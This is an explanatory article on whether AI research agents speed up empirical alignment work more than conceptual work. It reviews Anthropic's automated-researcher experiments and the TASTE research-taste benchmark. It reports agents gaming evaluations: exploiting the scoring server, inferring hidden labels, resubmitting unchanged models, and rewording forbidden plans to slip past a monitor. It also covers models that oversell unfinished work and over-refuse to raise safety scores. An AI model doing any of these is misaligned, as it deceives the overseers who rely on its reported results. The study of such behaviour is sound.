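# Does AI research assistance speed up empirical alignment work more than conceptual work?

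## The question and the terms it needs

AI alignment research is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems behave as the people who build and use them intend. Until recently people did all of this research, but AI agents now do part of it. These are systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, using tools such as a code editor and web search. They can propose a way to train a model, write the code, run the experiment and analyse the result. Many researchers hope that agents will help alignment keep pace with the rest of AI development, to which AI systems also contribute. That depends partly on whether agents help equally with all the work alignment needs. A common expectation is that they are much better at work where an experiment can show whether an idea worked than at work where researchers rely almost entirely on argument.

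### Two kinds of work

Sycophancy is a good example of a problem that suits experiment. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, define it as a model's caving to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth. To reduce it, a researcher measures a model on several benchmarks (sets of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers), trains the model in some new way, and measures again. Chen and colleagues express the change on each benchmark as a fraction:

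closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

The baseline is the score before the new training, and the optimum is the best possible score, 1. A model that starts at 0.4 and reaches 0.7 has closed half the gap, and a model that gets worse has a negative fraction. People still have to choose the benchmarks, and they can choose badly. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* (2026), the AI company's own summary of the study, warns that such evaluations are only proxies for real-world misbehaviour. But once the benchmarks are chosen, two people who disagree about a training method can run it and check the scores.

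One conceptual question is what it means for an AI system to have a goal. This matters for safety because a system with a bad goal may behave well for as long as good behaviour serves that goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives this danger as a reason to study goals as well as behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, work through a definition by MacDermott and colleagues. Under this definition, a system has a goal to the extent that assuming it pursues that goal predicts its behaviour well. For example, a mouse in a grid scores high for the goal of getting cheese if it always steps towards the cheese, and low if it wanders at random.

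Rajcic and Søgaard then remove the cheese from the grid. Every path is now equally good, so nobody can tell a mouse looking for cheese from one that is just wandering. MacDermott and colleagues had proved that a system always scores zero for a goal it cannot affect, which seems to deal with this case. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest score any behaviour could earn in that grid, so the mouse counts as being as goal-directed as anything could be there. Other problems have little to do with the formula. It is unclear whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or only to stop being hungry, and whether legally owning the cheese would satisfy the goal. The same doubts arise when the system is a language model on a server and the goal is to keep administrators away from its controls. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively,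 and that a measurement only indicates how well some formal model fits the system. Observing the mouse for longer would not settle the matter, because the dispute is about how to interpret its behaviour.

Work like that on sycophancy is *empirical alignment research*, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended and is tested by experiments on models. Work like that on goals is *conceptual alignment research*, which has the same aim but produces results that nobody can readily judge by experiment or formal proof. The terms follow Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, who compares conceptual work to philosophy and futurism, where people evaluate claims mainly by thinking and arguing about them. Carlsmith's examples include criticism of alignment methods that nobody can test yet, accounts of how an AI system might come to do harm, and overall strategies. adamShimi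 (2021), in *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research*, drew much the same distinction, with "applied" for "empirical", and insisted that it applies to pieces of research, not researchers. adamShimi also insisted that alignment needs both kinds, because good concepts are useless in time without a means of putting them into practice, and skill at shaping models is dangerous without an understanding of where to steer them.

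The line between empirical and conceptual work shifts over time. Carlsmith notes that ideas about AI deception that were once pure theory became testable as models grew more capable. Ordinary science also involves both kinds of work. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research* objected that Carlsmith underrates how much normal science depends on conceptual progress. The commenter gave the example of looking up how long the brain takes to reabsorb various neurotransmitters and finding very different numbers. More measurements would not have helped much, because somebody has to work out whether the experimenters were all measuring the same thing.

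Much conceptual work is called *deconfusion*, which means replacing a vague or contradictory idea, such as "agent" or "abstraction", with concepts clear enough to reason with. The word comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long worked on the theory of alignment. MIRI's *2018 update our new research directions*, by Nate Soares, describes deconfusion as becoming able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense", and uses infinity as an example. A ten-year-old hears that eight plus infinity is still infinity and asks why subtracting infinity from both sides doesn't make eight equal nothing. The best mathematicians of 1700 couldn't have answered either. Georg Cantor and others later supplied the missing concepts: two collections have the same size if their members can be paired one to one, adding eight members to an infinite collection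 doesn't change its size, and ordinary subtraction doesn't work for infinite sizes. A twenty-year-old can now learn this without Cantor's talent. Much of deconfusion's appeal is that once one person has clarified an idea, everyone else can learn it.

Soares thought that "optimization" and "aiming", as applied to AI, were still as confused as the concept of infinity was before Cantor. He acknowledged that outsiders had to judge MIRI's progress mostly by abstract argument, with only weak support from demonstrations of what the new understanding made possible. Demski, in *Deconfusion* (2021), adds that "deconfusion" can apply broadly to any subject or refer narrowly to a branch of alignment research.

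### Checking an answer

A *feedback loop* is the cycle of trying something, learning whether it worked, and trying again. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a tight loop in capabilities research, the work of making AI systems more able. A team trains a model, scores it on a benchmark, changes the training and repeats. Alignment researchers would most like to know whether a model will do something harmful once people rely on it, but they cannot safely release a dangerous model to find out. They study substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then have to judge what the results imply.

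That judgement is a *fuzzy* task, a term Bowkis and colleagues take from the alignment researcher Jan Leike. *Crisp* tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria of success, and experts reliably agree on the answers. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about them, as they do about what a research paper implies. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. On others, called hard-to-supervise tasks, human judgement is systematically flawed.

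The distinction between crisp and fuzzy does not exactly match the one between empirical and conceptual. An agent that searches for bad behaviour in a model is doing empirical work, but it must make fuzzy decisions about which behaviours to look for and how to read an ambiguous transcript. Theory is crisp where it consists of proofs. A mathematician or an AI system can write the definitions, theorem and proof in *Lean*, a programming language in which a computer accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. Lean does not check whether the definitions capture the intended idea, so a Lean proof of the result about mice and unreachable cheese would not answer Rajcic and Søgaard's complaint.

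An *outcome-gradable problem* is a research problem on which a fixed score measures success. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase for the problem given to a team of AI agents, and says that most of today's alignment research is not like this. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's shorter account of the same project, says the company chose the problem because agents could optimise against its single, objective measure. Success on such problems is therefore evidence about the part of the field most favourable to AI agents.

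### The argument under test

With these terms, the case for expecting uneven help runs as follows.

1. AI systems become reliable mainly on work whose results somebody can check, because developers use the checks to train and correct them.
2. In empirical alignment research, experiments provide checks.
3. In conceptual alignment research there is mostly no check except human judgement, which is a poor one.
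4. So AI systems will speed up empirical alignment work more than conceptual work.

The opening premise is an empirical claim about how AI systems acquire their abilities. Carlsmith gives two reasons to believe it. Developers can train a system directly on evaluation results, and even where they do not, they can improve it by trial and error if they can tell good work from bad. The premise would fail if skill learned on checkable work carried over to other work, which Carlsmith does not rule out. He found the AI systems of early 2025 decent at philosophy, better than most smart undergraduates, and he says it is not yet clear whether conceptual research will be much harder to automate. It might even be easier, since it does not require waiting for experiments to finish.

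The claim that experiments provide checks is also empirical, and it is safe only when limited to what the experiment measures. An experiment can establish that a model's sycophancy score rose from 0.4 to 0.7, but researchers still need fuzzy judgement to predict whether the model will be honest with a frightened patient.

The premise about conceptual work is partly true by definition, since "conceptual" here means work that experiment and proof cannot readily settle. Two other claims are empirical. The first is that human judgement does badly without experiment and proof. Carlsmith's evidence is that disagreement is more persistent in philosophy and politics than in the natural sciences. The second is that alignment needs a good deal of conceptual work. Carlsmith reports that some people think conceptual research is basically the only kind that matters, while others think it is basically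 irrelevant. Those who think it irrelevant can accept the whole argument without being troubled by it.

The conclusion is a prediction, and cases can count against it. The argument depends entirely on how easily work can be checked. If that is what matters, AI systems should do well on theory that ends in a machine-checked proof, and badly on experimental work where the scores are poor measures or the results are hard to interpret. Both findings would be surprising if the important difference were between experiments and ideas.

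### What "speeds up" can mean

The simplest meaning of "speed up" is more output per hour, such as more experiments, drafts, or proposed definitions. AI agents can clearly provide this, and it is the easiest kind of speedup to count.

More correct results per hour is a stricter standard. Suppose a group produces ten findings a month, of which eight are right, and with AI help produces a hundred, of which forty are right. Output has risen tenfold and correct findings fivefold, but wrong findings have risen from two to sixty, and someone has to separate them from the correct ones. Bowkis and colleagues argue that a larger volume of research brings more errors in total and pressures reviewers to read quickly, so that they catch fewer. Reviewers also can't rely on the AI agents to point out the weak spots. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt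 reports that AI systems often oversell their work, fail to mention problems and say they have finished when they clearly have not, mostly on larger and more difficult tasks.

People ultimately want faster progress on the whole problem, meaning an earlier date by which somebody knows how to build very capable AI systems safely. Correct results bring that date forward only if the solution needs them. Chen and colleagues, whose agents worked on sycophancy and nine other failures, say it is hard to measure whether automation accelerates progress towards aligned AI.

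Even perfectly correct help can do less for the whole than it does for the parts, because the slowest part comes to dominate. Take a project that needs 100 weeks, 70 of them for work that AI makes ten times faster and 30 for work that AI does not change. The 70 weeks shrink to 7, the 30 remain, and the project takes 37:

100 / (7 + 30) ≈ 2.7

So speeding up most of the work tenfold makes the whole project only 2.7 times faster. The unchanged part, which used to take less than a third of the time, now takes about four fifths. Even if AI did the other part instantly, the project would still take 30 weeks, making it only 3.3 times faster than it was without AI.

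Nobody has measured the real shares for alignment, and the calculation assumes that help with one part does nothing for the other. Wen and colleagues hope that it does help, because researchers can give the time that agents save on well-specified problems to vaguer and riskier ones. If the freed researchers halved the slow part, the project would take 22 weeks and the gain would rise to about 4.5 times. But some research is *serial work*, whose steps must follow one another, so adding workers does not shorten it in proportion. If the 30 weeks consist of one person developing each idea from the last, freeing up twenty colleagues may save very little time.

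People who expect AI to speed up empirical work more than conceptual work disagree about when to do foundational theory. Some think researchers should do it now, because AI will speed it up least. Others think researchers should leave most of it to more capable AI systems, and first work on making those systems trustworthy enough to do it.

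## Anthropic's automated researchers on problems with a score

In 2026, researchers at Anthropic twice gave teams of AI agents an alignment problem that could be scored numerically. In April, the agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. In August, they tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models. Anthropic calls such an agent an *automated alignment researcher* (AAR).

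### Learning from a weaker teacher

People may eventually have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. Nobody can run that experiment yet, but researchers can study a small version of it, in which a weak model plays the human and a stronger model plays the capable AI. Burns and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced this approach, and *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out its three steps:

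1. Researchers train a small model, the teacher, on correct labels.
2. The teacher labels new examples, making some mistakes, and the researchers train a larger model, the student, on those labels.
3. The researchers train another copy of the larger model on correct labels. Its performance is the ceiling, the best they could hope for from the student.

The *performance gap recovered* (PGR) is the share of the distance from teacher to ceiling that the student covers:

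PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher is right 65% of the time and the ceiling is 85%, a student that copies the teacher's mistakes stays at 65% and has a PGR of 0. A student that reaches 75% has a PGR of 0.5. One that reaches 85% has a PGR of 1, because it does as well as it would have if the teacher had made no mistakes.

The task in Wen and colleagues' study was to choose the better of two chat responses. The teacher had half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the student had four billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a best PGR of 0.23, which would be a student accuracy of 69.6% given the accuracies above. Nine agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days and reached 0.97, which would be a student accuracy of 84.4%. The agents' work took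 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

The comparison favored the agents. The people tuned published methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents also worked for 800 hours, whereas two people working twelve hours a day for a week would have put in 168. But 800 hours of skilled human research would cost much more than the agents' $18,000 and take much longer than five days, so the result is good evidence that agents can search for methods quickly and cheaply.

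Each agent had its own workspace and could read the others' findings in a shared forum. It could submit predictions as often as it liked to a server that returned a PGR. The researchers also gave each agent a vague starting direction, such as using tools to examine a model's internals or changing how much weight each training example gets. A team without such directions soon converged on a few similar ideas, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. That team still reached almost three times the human PGR, but it progressed more slowly and finished well below 0.97.

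More detailed guidance made the agents do worse. In earlier trials, Wen and colleagues prescribed a fixed sequence of planning, coding and testing, and the agents performed worse than when they organised the work themselves. When left alone, an agent would first run a small experiment to check the assumption behind an idea. The researchers also tried having Claude write many specific ideas in advance, but this went badly too, partly because many ideas that sounded principled didn't work. So the agents could succeed without being able to tell good ideas from bad ones by reasoning alone, because they could try an idea, see that it failed and move on. Conceptual researchers often can't test their ideas this way.

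### One of the agents' methods

One method the agents found uses the fact that the teacher is more reliable on some examples than on others. It estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be right and trains the student on those probabilities instead of the labels.

To do this, the method also uses the strong model's judgment from before any training. It prompts that model to choose the better response, using several wordings and presenting the two responses in both orders. Next it estimates how often the teacher is wrong on different kinds of examples, based on factors such as the teacher's confidence and whether the strong model agrees. It has no correct labels to compare with, so it chooses the error rates that best explain the teacher's labels. Finally, it combines the two judgments using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

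Suppose the teacher prefers response A, but the strong model gives A only a 20% chance of being better. If the teacher is right 60% of the time on examples like this one, the probability that A is better is

(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) ≈ 0.27

and the student learns to lean towards B, against its teacher. If the teacher is right 95% of the time on such examples, the same calculation gives 0.83, and the label stays with A. After training, the student is a better judge than the untrained model was, so the method uses it as the new second opinion and repeats the process. It reached a PGR of 0.78.

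Wen and colleagues describe most of the agents' ideas as simple and intuitive, though a few seemed alien. Understanding and verifying the ideas took the researchers far less time than coming up with them would have. The speedup comes from that difference, which they expect to shrink if agents that optimise only for results start producing methods that people find hard to follow.

### Where the methods stopped working

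A method may score well on one dataset only because it happens to suit that dataset. The researchers therefore tried the agents' two best ideas on two new tasks, judging whether solutions to mathematics problems were correct and judging whether computer code was correct. They allowed new numerical settings but no changes to the methods. According to Anthropic, the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still double the human baseline for code. The second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's untrained predictions, which were much poorer for code.

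In a trial on Claude Sonnet 4, one of Anthropic's production models, a method the agents had developed improved the results by only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The full report by Wen and colleagues identifies it as the probability method described above, which scored 0.78, so it's unknown how the 0.97 method would have done. Anthropic's summary nevertheless describes the method in this trial as the agents' most effective, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the winning method's effect had vanished in production. The trial was also a weak test of the probability method, because the researchers made the untrained model answer with a single letter, A or B, and its preferences came out too faint to correct many labels. They suspect that letting it reason first would have worked better. Even so, they conclude that the agents' ideas tend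 to exploit features of the data and models the agents developed them on.

The agents also exploited flaws in the scoring. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, and used this instead of the teacher's labels. In code, agents could run the programs to see whether they worked. Tricks like these raise the PGR without showing how to learn from a weak teacher. Other agents exploited the scoring server itself, keeping lucky runs or inferring some of the hidden labels from its replies. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten across hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic says its researchers detected and disqualified these entries.

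Researchers often guard against such shortcuts by testing a method on data from a different source. This failed for mathematics and code because the shortcuts also worked on the new data. The researchers had to understand how each method got its score to tell whether the score was meaningful. For the main search they used the chat task, which was harder to game. But the agents could query its test set without limit, so the 0.97 probably overstates the method's performance somewhat, and the results on tasks the agents had not seen are better evidence.

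### Ten measured failures

The August experiment by Chen, Wen and Kirchner used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, and much stricter scoring. The agents worked on one failure at a time, in models of two to seven billion parameters. Chen and colleagues report how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the best method closed for each failure:

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
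|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Says under pressure what it otherwise treats as false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys an instruction hidden in material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
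| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

Each percentage combines three to five benchmarks by a *geometric mean*: multiply the fractions together, then take the cube root if there are three, the fourth root if there are four, and so on. Suppose one method closes 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 of the gap on three benchmarks, and another closes 0.5 on each. By the ordinary average the first method wins, with 0.57 against 0.5. The geometric mean reverses the order:

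(0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1)^(1/3) = 0.4

(0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5)^(1/3) = 0.5

A method must improve every benchmark to score above zero, so an agent gains little from a trick that works on only one test.

Chen and colleagues checked whether this mattered by giving one team a single benchmark for prompt injection. The team's best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. Of two other benchmarks that measured the same failure, it closed 2% of the gap on one and made the model 12% worse on the other. They repeated the check on jailbreaks with three teams, each scored on a different benchmark. Every team improved on its own benchmark, but the winning methods made almost no difference, on average, to results on the tests the teams had not seen. The agents were equally able in all these runs, so whether their results generalized depended on how people had decided to score them.

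The agents worked in teams of five for up to 48 hours, after other agents had surveyed the published research. In each round, an agent chose a method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results, so that it could not invent a justification afterwards. A monitoring model then read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model. If the method passed, the agent had about half an hour on one graphics processor to train a model with it, and a separate program scored the trained model.

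### Tests the agents did not see

For each failure, the researchers kept one more benchmark hidden and used the operating system to block the agents' access to it. The top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The test was more demanding for hallucination, where the researchers used an entirely different dataset, than for power seeking, where they used other games from the same collection of text adventures. The gains also held when the researchers applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

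The researchers then ran audits with Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model invents a scenario and tries to provoke bad behaviour in conversation. Another model rates the worst thing the tested model did, from 1 for the safest behaviour to 10 for the most harmful. The agents' methods made models safer on almost every failure and at almost every length of conversation. For two failures, Chen and colleagues also audited methods from further down the rankings:

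| Method audited | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

On prompt injection, the audit agrees well with the benchmarks. The winner covered about 86% of the distance from the untrained model's rating to the safest one, and the agents had closed 79% of the gap on the benchmarks. On deception, the agents closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks, but the winner covered only about 28% of the distance in the audit. The two scales are not strictly comparable, since the audit counts only the worst moment of a hostile conversation. Still, a rating of 5.7 is far from safe, and the benchmark figure alone would not have suggested it. For both failures, most of the improvement in the audit came from reaching the middle of the ranking, and higher scores above that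 added little or nothing. Chen and colleagues caution that four methods on two failures are too few to establish a pattern.

A model can also become safer by getting worse at everything or refusing to help, so the agents' methods had to pass a check on general knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, but the methods passed because the tests were small enough that drops of this size could be chance. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a more cautiously worded version of the study, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) accordingly say that the methods "largely" preserve general capability; the other version omits the qualifier.

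Refusal caused more trouble on larger models. Twelve agents spent a week trying to reduce ten kinds of harm at once in a 32-billion-parameter model, with the audits as their score. The highest-scoring submission reached 48 out of 100 but failed a check that Chen and colleagues had added to catch models that refuse harmless requests. The best submission that passed scored 22. Nearly all the rejected submissions failed the same check, so without it the agents would have appeared more than twice as successful while making the model less useful.

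In a trial closer to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, before most of that model's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not change the training method. In 60 hours it tried over 50 solutions, and the best closed 65% of the gap, using about 2,400 examples. Anthropic gives 72% for the released model, which had its full alignment training. The result is much better than in the April trial on Sonnet 4, but the task and the measure were different. The agent was also optimising the audit score that the researchers used to compare the two models, and real alignment training has to address many problems that the audit does not cover.

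Cheating was rarer than the April experiment might suggest. A monitoring model found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. Some had built training data that imitated a benchmark, or had worded a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer, but none of those attempts reached the top three. The monitor relied partly on the agents' written reasoning, in which they often stated openly what they were doing. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent more intent on a high score might try harder.

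### Against 28 human researchers

To compare the agents with humans, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked in AI safety for an average of two and a half years and had each published on at least one of the failures. The researchers had up to eight hours per idea. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and after an average of 6.4 hours of searching, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On jailbreaks, the best human idea closed 10% of the gap and the agents' best method closed 67%. On sycophancy, the figures were 12% and 26%.

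The human researchers could not test their ideas, see what went wrong and try again. This is a severe handicap when failing to improve a single benchmark reduces the whole score to zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea that passed the capability check scored above zero, and a few rounds of testing might have rescued some of them. The agents' figure was also the best of about 150 attempts, and because scores vary by chance, luck is likely to have raised it. Chen and colleagues accept both points and do not treat this as a direct comparison. They add that researchers at the leading AI companies, with more time and stronger incentives, might have produced better ideas.

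The best human idea and the best agent method on deception were similar, which suggests that the agents' advantage had more to do with testing than with insight. Both train the model to give the same answer with and without pressure from the user. Without pressure, a small model may say that Canberra is the capital of Australia, then agree that it is Sydney when the user offers a tip for that answer. The human researcher proposed concentrating on questions where the model had given in. The agent added pairs of prompts that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one, so that the model could not succeed by contradicting everything. Chen and colleagues found that the agents relied on known ideas across the study. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods were versions of one published technique.

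Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 an hour for a human researcher. At those rates, five agents working for the full 48 hours cost $960, less than the $1,200 for a human to spend eight hours on one idea. Neither total includes the cost of training the models.

### Why human starting ideas helped only once

Chen and colleagues also gave each of 30 teams of agents one of the human ideas as a starting point, and let 30 other teams choose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. This seems to contradict the April experiment, where starting directions from people helped a great deal.

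The experiments tested somewhat different things. In April, each agent in a team received a different, vague suggestion, and the benefit came from keeping the agents' approaches different. In August, a whole team usually received the same detailed proposal, which tested whether an expert's idea is a better starting point than an agent's own. The closest August equivalent to the April setup was a set of jailbreak runs in which five agents each received a different human idea. Those teams explored more widely at first, but after about 20 methods they had converged as much as the others, and their results were no better.

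One possible explanation is that the suggestions in April were vague and those in August were specific, although specific ideas had also done badly in the April trials. Another is that well-studied failures have obvious good methods, which agents will find wherever they start. The August model was also newer, and the experiments differ in too many ways to tell which of these mattered. Chen and colleagues point out that the unguided teams had read the same survey of published research, most of it written by people, so the August result does not show that the agents could do without human ideas altogether.

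### What people still supplied

In both experiments, agents sped up the search for a training method once a score existed. They could try well over a hundred methods for most failures in two days, and many of the improvements on the August failures held up on tests the agents had not seen. This is a speedup of empirical alignment research even by the stricter standard of correct results per hour.

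People made the scores trustworthy. They chose the failures and defined each one as a specific behaviour. Before accepting a benchmark, they read about 25 of its examples and 25 model responses by hand. They decided how to combine the benchmarks, which tests to hide, and which side effects should disqualify a method. In April they also had to work out afterwards which high scores came from tricks. Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and carrying out ideas to designing evaluations. The single-benchmark runs strongly support this conclusion, at least for problems of this kind, because changing only the evaluation turned a general improvement into a useless one.

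Designing evaluations may be much harder for other problems. Chen and colleagues note that a new or very rare failure has no benchmark, so agents have nothing to optimise. Other failures may appear only after an AI system has worked on a task for days. If each attempt takes a week instead of half an hour, an agent that could have made 150 attempts can make very few. They therefore expect that alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. They suggest that AI systems could help by turning a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a full evaluation. Someone would still have to judge whether that evaluation measures the right thing, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that people may get such judgements wrong without noticing.

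Anthropic hopes that progress on the April problem will make fuzzy tasks easier. If a strong model can learn well from a flawed teacher, then people with imperfect judgement might be able to train AI systems to evaluate vague research questions, such as how to plan a project. The results so far give this only modest support, since the best method recovered less than half the gap on code. Success would also be hard to check on many fuzzy tasks, because computing a PGR requires correct labels for the test examples and nobody has them.

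## TASTE: can models tell which safety research is worth doing?

Anthropic's agents could try bad ideas because they soon got scores they could use to decide which ones to drop. A researcher choosing a project for the next four months has no such score. They must judge in advance which questions are worth asking and which experiments could answer them, an ability often called *research taste*.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can tell which safety research is worth doing. In its benchmark, the AI Safety Taste Evaluation, a model is given two proposals for safety research and has to pick the one an experienced researcher preferred. The best model chose correctly 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would get 77%.

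### Building the benchmark

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals in TASTE. To get questions for it to answer, Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals that professional researchers had written for Anthropic's Fellows Program, a four-month fellowship in empirical AI safety. Opus 4.6 read these and wrote questions that might have prompted them. In one question, a developer finds that defences against prompt injection do well on benchmarks but fail against new attacks, and asks what research would help. Baig and colleagues dropped the poor questions and added some of their own, for a total of 45. Opus 4.6 then wrote 80 proposals for each question, and several rounds of mostly automated selection cut these to three per question, or 135 in all.

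One of the proposals is to measure how much more often attacks on a monitoring system succeed when the attacking model knows about the system's side effects, such as delays while a monitor checks its work. Developers test monitoring by describing it to a model and asking the model to evade it, but a model working inside the system might also notice these side effects.

Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety judged the proposals, with four researchers assigned to each question. They scored each proposal from 1 (a typical idea from a language model) to 5 (worthy of an experienced full-time researcher) and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. Then they discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. They had about six minutes to read and score each proposal and four to discuss it.

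The initial scores were nearly useless as a standard, because when one researcher preferred one of two proposals, another agreed only 53% of the time. Discussion alone did not raise this figure. Agreement was clearly better than chance, at 68%, only when the researcher had both discussed the proposals and reported strong confidence. Baig and colleagues had a model sort 129 disagreements by cause. It attributed 17% to one person misreading the proposal, which a conversation can fix. But it attributed 23% to different expectations about how a technique or a future AI system would behave, and 21% to different views of how much importance, practicality and novelty should count.

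For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence, after discussion. This left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them. They therefore capped each proposal at ten appearances, which left 92 pairs from 50 proposals.

TASTE estimates human performance by comparing each researcher's preference with the scores of people who had not discussed the proposals with that researcher. The two agreed on 77% of the 85 pairs without a tie. This figure could have been anywhere from 70% to 82% if the limit on appearances had removed different pairs. The researchers had each talked to a colleague, and the pairs were chosen for being clear, whereas each model worked alone. People making a quick judgement by themselves might do much worse.

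### Scores close to guessing

Baig and colleagues tested nineteen models, which averaged 52%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came first with 60% and was the only model they could distinguish from chance, and only narrowly. Kimi K3 scored 59% and Grok 4.5 scored 58%. Some models that lead on other kinds of work did no better than chance, including Claude Opus 5 with 51% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol with 48%. Gemini 3.1 Pro came last with 41%.

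With so few pairs, luck matters a great deal. The standard error, which measures how much a score would typically vary by chance, is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 92) ≈ 0.051

Fable 5's true accuracy could be between roughly 50% and 70%, based on a 95% interval of about two standard errors each way. Fable 5 also had the highest score of the nineteen models. If all nineteen had guessed at random, there would still have been about an even chance of at least one scoring 60% or more.

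The calculation also wrongly assumes that the pairs are independent. Four proposals appear ten times each and account for 40 of the 92 pairs, so a model that misjudges one of them can get many pairs wrong. In the extreme case, where a model gets all ten of a proposal's pairs right or all ten wrong, the interval would widen to about 38% to 82%. The true uncertainty lies between these two calculations. Baig and colleagues also scored the 52 pairs that contain none of the four proposals. Fable 5 got 62% of these right and the researchers about 70%, which reduces the human lead from 17 points to 8. A difference of 8 points on 52 pairs could easily be chance.

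There is some evidence that Fable 5 did more than guess. Its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% as Baig and colleagues let it reason for longer, and by the same amount when it scored each proposal separately. No other model improved in both settings.

Some of the errors also look more like a failure to follow instructions than a lack of taste. Judges were instructed not to focus on how well a proposal answered the original question, because all of the proposals answered it well enough. The models got the same instructions but often favored the proposal that answered the question more closely. This hurt accuracy most on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 got 31% of those right, compared with 69% of the other 74. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, five leading models improved by an average of 17 points on the 18 pairs.

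### Choosing an experiment and running one

AI systems did not do well on TASTE, even though all its proposals are for empirical research. Judging a proposal is much like conceptual work, because the experiment can't provide a check until somebody has run it. Before that, a researcher has to argue about what it would show and whether anyone should care. The researchers' own agreement rate of 53% suggests that people find this hard too.

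Models do much better when they can learn from results as they go. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI development. The model under test designed an experiment, a separate coding agent ran it and reported the result, and the model decided what to try next. Sherburn measured taste by how little computing a model needed to match the best expert attempt on each problem. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, meaning it would need 10 hours of computing where the expert used 23. The 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model's lead could be small. Its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the expert's.

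TasteVal and TASTE differ in too many ways to compare directly. TasteVal covers AI development in general, and its best model is newer than those in the TASTE results. It also fixes the problem in advance, although Sherburn counts choosing a problem as part of research taste. Still, the results fit the idea that feedback matters more than whether the work is empirical.

Poor taste does little harm when experiments are quick to run. A team of agents that can test 150 methods in two days doesn't need to know beforehand which will work. An organisation that can fund ten four-month projects does need to know beforehand which are worth running. If it delegates that choice to a model whose picks are close to guesses, faster experiments will not make up for asking the wrong questions.

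### Agreeing with experts and being right

TASTE records which proposals researchers preferred. Nobody has carried out all 50 projects to see which were the most informative. That would take 400 person-months if two people worked on each project for four months, as in the Fellows Program. Even then, people might disagree about which results mattered, because the value of much safety research depends on what future AI systems will be like.

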